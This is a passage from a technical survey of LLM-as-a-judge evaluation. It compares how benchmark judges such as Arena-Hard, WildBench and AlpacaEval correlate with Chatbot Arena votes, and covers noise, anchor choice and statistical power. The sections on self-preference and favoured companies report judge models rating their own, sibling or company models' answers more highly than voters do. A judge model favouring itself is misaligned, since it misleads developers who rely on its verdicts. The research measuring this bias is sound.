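Chance can explain most of the spread. The confidence interval for the 0.904, by Fisher's method, runs from 0.78 to 0.96, which includes the 0.932. The choice of models probably also matters, because MT-Bench's correlation in the same study is 0.79, compared with 0.90 on the original 20 models. The 23 models span 257 Arena points, but ten of them lie within 48 points of each other in the lower half, where small errors can easily change the order.

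The 0.857 is even less certain. A ranking of nine models without ties cannot produce this value, but a ranking of eight can, so Arena-Hard probably lacked a score for one of the nine. With eight models, the interval runs from 0.38 to 0.97, and moving just one model three places would lower a perfect correlation to 0.857.

The highest correlation comes from a comparison with votes on hard prompts. It almost equals the 0.967 that the Arena-Hard paper found with the same kind of ranking, even though the sets of models differ. This supports the idea that matching prompt difficulty improves the correlation.

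Zhao and colleagues also report a correlation of only 0.454 after expanding their comparison to 15 models, which is hard to reconcile with the published scores. Lin lists Arena-Hard scores and hard-English Arena scores for eight of those models, and the two sets have a Spearman correlation of 0.95. Arena-Hard would have to rank the other seven very differently from the Arena to lower the correlation that far, yet its leaderboard puts two of the strongest of those seven, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, near the top. An error in the data, such as missing scores recorded as zeros, seems more likely.

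The same judge can give very different results on different tests. Llama 3 70B reached a correlation of only 0.705 on Arena-Hard, but Luo and colleagues report 0.992 for it on their own test, WizardArena. They adapted the judge's instructions, had it grade both answers in each pair from 1 to 10, used 2,000 prompts and matched every model against every other. Their 23 models also covered a wider range of strengths. Any of these differences could have contributed, so a low correlation on one proxy does not prove that a judge is unsuitable for others.

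### WildBench's correlations

Lin checked WildBench against votes on hard English prompts from May 20, 2024, using 14 models and then only the strongest six:

| Score | Pearson, top 6 | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 | Kendall's tau, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.912 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.846 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 | 0.890 |
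| AlpacaEval, ordinary | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.868 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.924 | 0.818 |

WildBench's headline correlation of 0.98 comes from the first column, which covers only six models. The interval is 0.86 to 1.00 for WB-Reward and 0.37 to 0.99 for Arena-Hard, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The Pearson correlation also penalizes win rates, because equal steps in Arena score do not produce equal steps in win rate. Dubois and colleagues used the Spearman correlation for this reason, and by that measure Arena-Hard and WB-Reward are nearly equal.

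The top six were not closely matched by today's standards. They ranged from GPT-4 Turbo, with 1251 points, to Llama 3 8B, with 1144.

On all 14 models, length control lowered AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation from 0.960 to 0.924, although it had raised the correlation on the earlier set of 38. The two comparisons used different models and different human rankings, so the reversal has no single clear cause. WildBench also corrects for length, by turning a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters. Lin chose a limit of 500 because it gave the closest match with human votes, but on all 14 models the Pearson correlation rose only from 0.973 to 0.976, and the Spearman correlation fell from 0.978 to 0.974.

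## How far judge models follow human voters

A judge model can disagree with many individual votes and still rank chatbots in nearly the same order as the voters, because random errors largely cancel out over many battles. A bias toward certain models remains however many battles the judge decides, and can change the ranking.

### Random errors and bias

Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in 60% of battles, B to C in 60% and, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, A to C in 69%. Two imaginary judges decide the same battles. The first picks the voter's choice in a random 70% of battles and the other answer in the rest. The second copies the voters, except that it turns a quarter of C's losses into wins.

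| | Voters | Judge with random errors | Judge that favours C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 54% | 60% |
| B beats C | 60% | 54% | 45% |
| A beats C | 69% | 58% | 52% |
| Verdicts that match the vote | – | 70% | 89% |
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, C, B |

The second judge matches far more votes but puts C above B. The first gets the order right because its errors affect all three models alike and only shrink the gaps between them. If a judge reverses a fraction $e$ of the votes at random, a win rate of $w$ becomes

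$$w' = \frac12+(1-2e)\left(w-\frac12\right)$$

With $e = 0.3$, A's margin over B shrinks from 10 points to 4, so it takes about 600 battles instead of about 100 to distinguish it from an even split. A developer can pay for the extra verdicts, but more verdicts from the second judge would only strengthen the false conclusion that C beats B.

A judge can also be less noisy than the voters. If 60% of voters would prefer model A's answer on each prompt, a judge that always chose A would disagree with 40% of the votes but would identify the better model within a few prompts.

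Researchers often measure verdict-level agreement, meaning how often judge and voter pick the same answer, with Cohen's kappa. It corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Two raters who each choose the left answer half the time will agree on 50% of battles by chance, so 65% agreement gives a kappa of 0.3.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, discuss the hope that judges can rank well even when their individual verdicts are poor, which they trace to two studies from 2025. In *JuStRank*, Gera and colleagues compared 48 judge set-ups by how well their rankings matched a human leaderboard. Gao and colleagues varied the prompts, the judges, the comparison format and the method of combining verdicts. Both groups found that how well a judge does on single verdicts can differ from how well it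 ranks. This gives the hope some support, but it also means that good verdicts do not guarantee a good ranking.

### Five judges on 4,000 battles

Han and Kim registered this hope as a prediction before collecting the main data. They expected a median kappa below 0.6 and a median Kendall's tau above 0.8. The median kappa was below 0.6, but the median tau was not above 0.8.

The judges evaluated 4,000 battles between nine models from a public LMArena release, with votes cast between April and July 2025. Each battle had a single prompt and a clear winner. The judges saw the prompt and both answers without the models' names, gave a short justification and chose A, B or a tie. Each judge decided every battle twice, once with the answers in each order, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

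| Judge | Kappa | Kendall's tau | Spearman | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 15 |
| Majority of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 4 |

The kappas look especially low because Han and Kim excluded tied votes, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. The judges declared ties in 12% to 22% of battles. If votes and verdicts split evenly between left and right, the kappas imply that when the judges chose a side, Luna matched about 54% of the votes and Flash-Lite about 70%.

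Opus and Sonnet followed the voters less closely than Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model from the same company. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they did not test this. Greater consistency did not mean closer agreement with the voters either. Opus was the least affected by the order of the answers, giving the same result in both orders in 89% of battles, compared with 83% for Haiku.

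#### Favoured companies

Han and Kim also measured how much more often each judge favoured a company's models than the voters did, in percentage points:

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |

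These preferences largely explain the rankings. The voters put Google and OpenAI models in the first four places and Anthropic models in the last three. Half of the 36 pairs compared an Anthropic model with another company's, so Luna's strong preference for Anthropic could account for most of its 15 errors. Opus and Sonnet both moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth, which accounts for at least three of each judge's six errors.

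The preferences of Flash-Lite and Haiku are harder to interpret because they point the same way as the human ranking. An unbiased judge would show this pattern if it were less noisy than the voters. If 60% of voters prefer Google's model and the judge prefers it on 72% of prompts, the table records a 12-point preference for Google, even though the judge has identified the right winner. Flash-Lite may therefore not be favouring its own maker, especially since Haiku, an Anthropic model, shows a similar preference for Google.

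If the preferences are real biases, however, the two best judges' agreement with voters was partly luck. A bias against Anthropic barely lowers agreement when voters rank its models last. It would lower agreement more on a leaderboard like the one from November 2026, where Claude Opus 4.6 was among the top ten.

#### Adding a second judge

Developers without human votes often check a result by repeating the test with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tried this with the three low-cost judges on the 23 pairs of models for which the voters had a statistically clear preference:

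| Judges | Pairs with a clear conclusion | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, requiring agreement raised the share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%. The interval for that gain was 5 to 19 points. But the whole gain came from removing Luna's mistakes. A developer who started with Haiku and used Luna as a check would have lost 15 of Haiku's 22 correct conclusions and kept its only wrong one, because Luna made the same mistake, as did Flash-Lite.

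Without human votes, the developer could not tell which situation applied, because agreement between Haiku and Flash-Lite looks the same as agreement between Haiku and Luna. A majority vote of all five judges was no safer, since it ranked the models less accurately than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone.

#### Adding more battles

Han and Kim then drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 or 100 battles for each pair. They considered a sample size large enough if at least 95% of the samples favored the model that the voters preferred overall. With human votes, 25 battles were enough for 15 of the 23 pairs, while seven pairs needed 50 and one needed 100. With verdicts from Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 were enough for 22 pairs, so these verdicts were less noisy than individual votes.

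For the other judges, more battles often did not help. Sonnet failed to reach the voters' conclusion on six pairs at any sample size, Opus on eight and Luna on 16. The biased judge in the invented example behaves the same way. Using a small set of human votes to choose the judge would help more than collecting thousands of extra verdicts from the wrong one.

Luna may have performed poorly because Han and Kim ran it with reasoning switched off, while Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly. The researchers also dropped a planned sixth judge for practical reasons after seeing the results for the three Anthropic models. Leaving out Luna as well raises the median tau only to 0.78, still below the predicted 0.8. With nine models, each judge's tau is consistent with purely random errors, so the differences between companies are better evidence of bias than the rankings.

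### Closely matched chatbots and data-science reports

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, introduce an open-source program that runs several judge-based tests with interchangeable judges. They used it to compare ten combinations of judge and instructions on battles from the same LMArena release. They chose the 20 models with the most battles and 100 random English prompts for each. These are some of the results:

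| Judge | Kappa | Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.47 to 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.41 to 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.37 to 0.91 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.29 to 0.92 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.03 to 0.80 |

The judge with the highest Spearman correlation does not have the highest kappa, but the intervals are too wide to rank the judges by correlation. Within the Qwen3.5 family, kappa rose with model size but the correlation did not. Skywork-Critic, the only judge trained specifically for judging, had the lowest correlation and kappa. Gemma was the cheapest of the ten judges and tied for the highest kappa.

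Lushtaku and colleagues attribute the low correlations to their choice of models, which were stronger and closer together than those in the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard papers. Correlations are expected to drop when the models span a narrower range of ability, an effect called range restriction. Gemini 3.1 Flash reached a correlation of 0.75 with the instructions from Arena-Hard, whereas Arena-Hard had reached 0.93 in 2024 with its own judge, prompts and models. Sampling noise must also explain part of the drop. For evenly matched models, a win rate based on 100 prompts has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, or about 70 Arena points.

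Lushtaku and colleagues tested three open judges on every language with at least 100 battles. For three languages, they could not rule out that the judges did no better than chance, so their program excludes these languages by default.

Range restriction is a weaker explanation for the results from DSArena, a live arena for data analysis, because the models there were far from evenly matched. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) had visitors submit a dataset and a task, read complete reports from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The leading model, Claude Opus 5, was 133 points ahead of the second and 358 above the average of the 12 models.

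Sun and colleagues had three judges decide 500 of the battles:

| Judge | Verdicts that match the vote | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.64 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.46 |

The judges matched about two-thirds of the votes, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.33 if the votes divide evenly between the two sides. That is about twice the best kappa in the JudgeArena test, yet the judges' rankings agreed less closely with the voters' ranking than they did in that test. The comparison is rough because only 12 models were ranked. By Fisher's method, the interval for Sonnet's correlation is 0.11 to 0.89. Each model also appeared in only about 83 of the 500 battles, so the human ranking is uncertain too.

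In the DSArena data, when one report had more figures, voters chose it 70% of the time and the judges 57%. Voters also favoured reports with more pages 11 percentage points more often than the judges did. The judges more strongly preferred reports whose authoring model had run more tools and produced more files than voters did. The judges' explanations emphasised validation, consistent numbers and statistical support.

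### How much is voter noise?

In September 2026, Arena published its own comparison, *Self-Preference of AI Judges*. Twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026, according to Han and Kim's summary. The models agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time.

If the twelve judges had each matched the voter 60% of the time and erred independently, a unanimous verdict would have matched the vote more than 99% of the time. Their disagreements with voters must therefore overlap heavily. Han and Kim found the same overlap on a smaller scale. In battles where Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all chose a side, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, against 3.5% expected from independent errors.

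The overlap in the judges' disagreements with voters could come from shared biases or from noise in the votes. If one visitor in six clicks on the answer that almost everyone else would consider worse, three perfect judges would all disagree with that same sixth of the votes. Each battle has only one vote, so neither study can directly separate the two explanations.

Other evidence suggests that much of the disagreement between judges and voters is noise. Lushtaku and colleagues re-judged 200 battles themselves and matched the original votes with a kappa of only 0.2. They say their automatic judges did better, but all ten had lower kappas. With two equally common choices, a kappa of 0.2 means about 60% agreement, so a unanimous panel of judges may match a voter about as often as another person does. The graduate students who re-judged battles for Chiang and colleagues agreed with the voters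 more often, but they worked more carefully, and the models of that time probably differed more from one another.

Most of the judges' shared disagreement with voters also disappeared when Han and Kim averaged over battles. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite were all wrong together on only one of the 23 clear pairs. If shared biases caused most of their disagreements with individual voters, the three judges should have been wrong together on more pairs.

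Unpredictable voting cannot explain all of the judges' errors, because a model trained on votes can predict votes more accurately than the judges do. To produce its AutoEval scores, Arena trained a reward model on millions of votes. This model gives each answer a single score, and it predicts votes 8% to 10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Arena tested this reward model on chatbots released after its training data ended in April 2026. The resulting ranking correlated with the live one at above 0.98. Across more than 40 models, it picked the better of two more than 90% of the time when their scores were over 10 Arena points apart. The correlation is probably high partly because the models vary widely in strength, but the second result is impressive however much they vary, because a model with a 10-point lead wins only 51.4% of battles. However, AutoEval uses fresh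 prompts from the arena and combines its verdicts with human votes on the other models, advantages that a fixed test set lacks.

### Where the judges' preferences come from

#### Presentation

Rewriting an answer without improving it can change a judge model's verdict. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes a 2026 study of this effect from Microsoft and Yonsei University. GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases when the researchers turned an answer into a comprehensive list, and in 36.6% when they changed its length. The average across five features of presentation was 28.6%.

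Human voters also respond to length and formatting, so a judge model's sensitivity to them makes it a worse proxy only where it differs from the voters' own. A judge that favored lists exactly as much as voters do would predict their votes better than one that ignored lists. In DSArena, voters favored figures more than the judges did. The usual style corrections would not adjust for that preference, because they do not count charts.

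#### Self-preference

Arena reported that judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. For example, if voters chose a model's answers in 40% of its battles, the model would choose its own answers in 68%. Most of the twelve judges also favoured answers from sibling models.

Earlier research also found that judge models can favour their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine judges with expert human ratings on more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores than warranted to their own answers and to those of models from the same family. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that stronger ones often favour their own answers more, so using a stronger judge does not solve the problem.

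Some apparent self-preference arises because a model that answers a question wrongly will often fail to recognise the right answer when it acts as the judge. It may then pick its own wrong answer, but it would have picked the same answer from any other model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) corrected for this and found that only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Self-preference also depends on the task. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested four models on revising texts to meet checkable instructions and found little or no self-preference.

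Judge models may favour their own writing because it is familiar. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study from 2024, measured each text's perplexity, or how surprising its wording is to the judge. Judges rated unsurprising texts more highly than humans did, even when the judge had not written them. If familiarity is the cause, a judge would also favour other models that write as it does.

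Developers often train new models on text that an existing model has written. Li et al. (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favour models trained on their output, and that this bias is harder to detect than ordinary self-preference. Excluding models made by the judge's own company would not remove the bias. A developer who trains a chatbot on GPT-generated answers and evaluates it with a GPT judge may see an improvement that voters would not notice.

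#### Verdicts that do not follow the criteria

A judge's overall verdict may also have little to do with the criteria in its instructions. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, audited Arena-Hard by asking judges to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. They used regression to predict the verdict from the five ratings:

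| Judge | Variance in verdicts that the ratings do not explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ 32B | 52% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 71% to 90% |

QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 did best when they reasoned before answering. The unexplained part can include random noise, qualities missing from the list, or criteria whose importance varies by prompt. When the unexplained part is large, a verdict is hard to interpret but not necessarily wrong.

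The ratings for different criteria were also nearly interchangeable, with a rank correlation above 0.93 for most pairs. Some correlation is reasonable, since strong models tend to be better at many things. But completeness and conciseness should often conflict, so the judges' general impression probably influenced every rating.

After Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Arena-Hard's model scores, the criteria explained almost all of the variance. They argue that the conversion conceals the judges' uncertainty. Averaging is supposed to remove random noise, so orderly scores are not a fault in themselves, but a consistent bias can produce a ranking just as orderly as one based on good judgement. The audit used Feuer and colleagues' own five-part instructions and judges that are now old, and it measured consistency with the criteria rather than agreement with voters.

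### Who is right when they differ?

In 37 of the DSArena battles, the three judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Voters chose the more correct report in 15 of these battles, or 41%. Among the judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiMo V2.6 Pro each chose it in 29, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 25. One task was a survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event. The voter chose the report with the stronger charts, but all three judges chose the other one. Two of them praised it for handling incomplete observations properly and for not treating a non-significant result as proof that two groups were the same.

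This suggests that the judges were right more often, but the test is partly circular because the judges decided which reports were more correct. Independent statisticians would have to check the 37 pairs to settle whether they were. Even then, a visitor who needed to understand the data quickly might have had good reason to prefer clear charts.

Voters overlook factual errors, as the graduate students found. Arena acknowledged the problem in July 2026 by launching a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes. But judge models cannot replace fact-checking, because they are least reliable on questions they cannot answer themselves. Giving a judge a reference solution helps, as it did when GPT-4 judged mathematics answers.

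The choice of judge depends on what a developer wants to know. The best judge for predicting an Arena score is one whose ratings match the voters' preferences, including their tolerance for well-presented mistakes. A reward model trained on votes is likely to learn that tolerance too. For a tool that analyses clinical data, a judge that disagrees with voters about a survival analysis may be the better choice.

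## Arranging the comparisons between models

With a judge and a set of prompts in hand, a developer still has to decide which answers to compare. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare every model with one anchor. A developer can also compare every pair of models, run a knockout tournament on each prompt, or place a new model among battles that a live arena has already recorded. For $M$ models and $N$ prompts, these designs need different numbers of judgements:

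| Design | Judgements | 22 models, 750 prompts | Adding a 23rd model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One anchor from the group | $(M-1)N$ | 15,750 | 750 |
| Every pair | $M(M-1)N/2$ | 173,250 | 16,500 |
| Knockout tournament | $(M-1)N$ | 15,750 | up to 16,500 |
| Placement among recorded battles | none for models already recorded | 0 | the developer's choice, often about 1,000 |

An anchor from outside the group adds another $N$ judgements, and judging each pair of answers in both orders doubles every figure. Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical as models are added. With 750 prompts, it would take 68 million judgements for the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard, against about 320,000 with an anchor. The last column matters most for a team that tests a new checkpoint every few days.

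### One anchor compared with every pair

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much accuracy is lost by comparing models only with a single anchor instead of with each other. They had five open judge models compare every pair of 22 models, ranging from OpenAI's o3 to Llama 4 Maverick, on all 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, for a total of 866,250 judgements. Each model's battles with the other 21 give the ranking it would have produced as the only anchor. The researchers compared each of these rankings with the same judge's ranking from all pairs, and with the human scores on Chatbot Arena's text leaderboard in September 2025.

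With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the anchor rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.90 with the all-pairs ranking, but only 0.48 with the human ranking. The other judges gave similar results:

| Judge | Average anchor and all pairs | Average anchor and humans | All pairs and humans | Worst anchor and humans | Best anchor and humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
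| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

An average anchor therefore recovers most of the judge's full ranking, which takes eleven times as many judgements. But the full ranking is hardly closer to the voters' ranking than the anchor's is. The correlations with the voters' ranking are consistent with 21 models, so one of the 22 probably had no usable score. Those 21 models form 210 pairs, and the average anchor's tau of 0.48 means that about 55 of them are in the wrong order. Comparing every pair leaves 53 in the wrong order, so the 157,500 extra judgements correct fewer than two pairs on average. With Qwen3 8B, the extra judgements make the match with the voters' ranking slightly worse.

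Extra comparisons cannot remove a judge's biases or change the mix of prompts. Arena-Hard v2.0 has only hard and creative-writing prompts, whereas the human ranking covers everything visitors ask, so even a judge that copied voters perfectly would not reach a tau of 1. Arena-Hard reached a tau of 0.80 in 2024. The models, judges, prompts and human ranking have all changed since then, so the drop to about 0.5 has no single clear cause. The anchor is probably not the cause, because the all-pairs rankings are just as far from the human ranking.

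### Why the strongest model makes a poor anchor

The choice of anchor matters much more than it appears to from the averages. The gap in agreement with humans between the best and worst anchors ranges from 0.16 for Qwen3 8B to 0.30 for GPT-OSS 20B. These gaps come from the full results for each anchor, which differ somewhat from the paper's summary.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that choosing an anchor matters about as much as choosing a judge, since the all-pairs rankings of the five judges differ by up to 0.18 in their agreement with humans. Comparing extremes exaggerates the anchor's importance, because the best and worst of 22 options will usually lie further apart than the best and worst of five. The standard deviations, a fairer comparison, are 0.04 to 0.07 across anchors and 0.07 across judges, so the conclusion roughly holds.

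With every judge, o3 was the worst anchor, whether the reference was the human ranking or the all-pairs ranking. It was also the strongest model in DeepSeek-V3's ranking. A very strong anchor beats nearly every other model, so their win rates are all close to zero.

Suppose model P is rated 35 Arena points above model Q. Against an anchor halfway between them, the Bradley–Terry model predicts win rates of 52.5% and 47.5%, a gap of 5 percentage points. Against an anchor 300 Arena points above P, it predicts 15.1% and 12.7%, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. Win rates near zero vary less by chance, which partly offsets the smaller gap, but a developer would still need about twice as many prompts to tell P and Q apart. An anchor far below both models causes the same problem because both win rates are then close to 100%.

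Don-Yehiya and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted each anchor's agreement with the all-pairs ranking against the anchor's own position. The curve was an upside-down U, with the best anchors in the middle. They repeated the experiment on AlpacaEval's prompts with 11 models, which form 55 pairs:

| Anchor on AlpacaEval | Tau with all pairs | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.96 | 1 |
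| Qwen2 72B | 0.96 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 5 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.60 | 11 |

Falcon 40B, an open model from 2023, was much weaker than most of the others. AlpacaEval uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo as its anchor, and the two versions in the experiment reached 0.89 and 0.78.

The case against weak anchors is less convincing when rankings are compared with human votes. The judge DeepSeek-V3 ranked Llama 4 Maverick near the bottom, yet using Maverick as the anchor gave an agreement with humans of 0.45, close to the average of 0.48 across anchors. With three of the other four judges, Maverick did better than the average anchor. It may not have been weak enough to lower agreement much.

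An anchor can be too strong to separate small open models. When Lushtaku and colleagues ran eight of them on Arena-Hard v2.0, five had win rates of 4% or less. Tiny-Aya-Global won 2% of its comparisons and EuroLLM-9B won 1%, with overlapping intervals. On AlpacaEval, the same two models won 15% and 9%, and their intervals did not overlap. The two tests also use different prompts, but a test cannot rank models well when most of them lose almost every comparison.

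Arena-Hard v2.0 uses o3 Mini as its anchor for hard prompts. This anchor suited the 22 models in the anchor study, where the ranking it produced had a tau of 0.95 with DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking. It would suit a group of leading models from late 2026 less well, because a middling anchor becomes weak as new models improve. Replacing the anchor solves that problem, but old and new scores can then no longer be compared directly.

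### Informative prompts and statistical power

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure the waste with a quantity they call informativeness. They number Arena-Hard's five verdicts from −2 for a clear loss to the anchor to 2 for a clear win. A prompt is informative about two models if their verdicts differ. If the anchor narrowly beats P and clearly beats Q, the verdicts are −1 and −2, and the prompt counts in P's favour. If it clearly beats both, the prompt reveals nothing about which is better, however different their answers are. An anchor's informativeness is the share of informative cases over all prompts and all pairs of models:

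$$I=\frac{1}{N\binom{M}{2}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a<b}\mathbf{1}\left[v_{i,a}\neq v_{i,b}\right]$$

Here $v_{i,a}$ is model $a$'s verdict on prompt $i$, and the bracket counts 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 otherwise.

If the judge could only declare wins and losses, even the best anchor would separate only about half of the pairs of models on a prompt. When a fraction $p$ of the models beats the anchor, about $2p(1-p)$ of the pairs have one winner and one loser. That share is 50% when half the models win, 32% when a fifth win and 18% when a tenth win.

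Allowing five verdicts raises these figures because it separates narrow defeats from heavy ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness ranged from 45% for o3 to 61% for o3 Mini. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. A score that counts only wins can't distinguish the other models on those prompts, but one that uses the degree of defeat can still tell some of them apart.

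The number of prompts a test needs follows from a standard power calculation. Suppose the better of two models does better on 55% of the informative prompts. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The number of informative prompts needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\times 0.5+0.842\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.55-0.5}\right)^2\approx 617$$

The constant 1.645 comes from the 5% level and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. Dividing 617 by the informativeness gives the total number of prompts needed. This is about 1,370 with o3 as the anchor (617/0.45) and about 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0.

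| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts | Total with o3 Mini | Total with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 15,500 | 25,300 | 34,300 |
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

The first row applies the same formula to the margin between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026. The comparison is approximate, because a share of informative prompts is not exactly the same as a share of arena battles. But 750 prompts would be too few to separate two models that close, whichever anchor was used. By the same conversion, a 55% share corresponds to 35 Arena points, more than separated first place from tenth.

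A test that uses the size of the difference between the two verdicts, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, needs fewer prompts. In a simulation at 54% informativeness, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that it needed 930 prompts to detect the 55% share, compared with 1,143 for a test that only counts which model did better.

They also varied the number of prompts from 50 to 750. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the all-pairs ranking agreed with humans about equally well on average at every size. Rankings based on a single anchor model agreed less at first, on average, and caught up at around 600 prompts, though the ranking with o3 as the anchor stayed far behind. A developer with only 100 prompts therefore gains more from comparing extra pairs of models than one with 750.

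A small pilot can identify a bad anchor. Informativeness estimates for all 22 candidate anchors, based on ten prompts and at least three models, correlated at 0.86 or more with the full results. The strongest and weakest models consistently ranked among the least informative anchors.

A pilot cannot find the anchor that best predicts human votes. Across the 22 anchors, informativeness explained 59% of the variance in agreement with DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking. But an anchor's agreement with that ranking correlates at only about 0.3 with its agreement with humans, and at about 0.1 without o3. Qwen3 235B, for example, was one of the worst anchors for recovering the judge's full ranking but the second-best for matching human votes. Avoiding the extremes is sound advice, but the differences among the remaining anchors could easily be due to chance.

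Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend dropping the general-purpose anchor when the question is narrower than a full ranking. With only two or three models, a developer can compare every pair using no more judgements than an outside anchor would need. For testing whether a new training method beats an old one, the natural comparison is with the old model. Successive checkpoints can also be compared directly, and because they are usually close in strength, this avoids the problem of extreme anchors.

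### Verdicts that go in circles

Ranking models through an anchor assumes that verdicts are transitive, meaning that if A beats the anchor and the anchor beats B, A would also beat B. Judge models' verdicts are not always transitive. On a single prompt, a judge might prefer A to B because A is correct, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is more complete.

Circles can also appear in the averages when every single verdict is consistent. Suppose a test has equal numbers of coding, science and fiction prompts, and the judge ranks the models A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on science and C, A, B on fiction. A then beats B on two-thirds of the prompts, B beats C on two-thirds, and C beats A on two-thirds. The ranking depends entirely on the anchor:

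| Anchor | Win rates against the anchor | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | B 33%, C 67% | C, A, B |
| B | A 67%, C 33% | A, B, C |
| C | A 33%, B 67% | B, C, A |

Comparing every pair gives models A, B and C each a win rate of 50%. That is a fair summary, although it doesn't show that each is best at something. Adding other models to the comparison would help only if they broke the tie.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judge models have circular preferences, such as preferring model A to B, B to C, and C to A. Rankings therefore change with the anchor, the model that the others are compared against. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who summarise that work, accept that individual verdicts form circles but argue that the effect mostly averages out over hundreds of prompts.

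Their own data support them, at least for middling anchors. With Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, DeepSeek-V3's ranking as judge differed from its all-pairs ranking on only 5 of 231 pairs of models, so circular preferences and random errors together cannot have changed more pairs than that. With o3 as the anchor, 21 pairs differed, but saturation alone can explain those. Circular preferences are therefore a good reason to distrust a close result that depends on one anchor, but they are unlikely to explain the large gap between judges and voters.

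### Knockout tournaments

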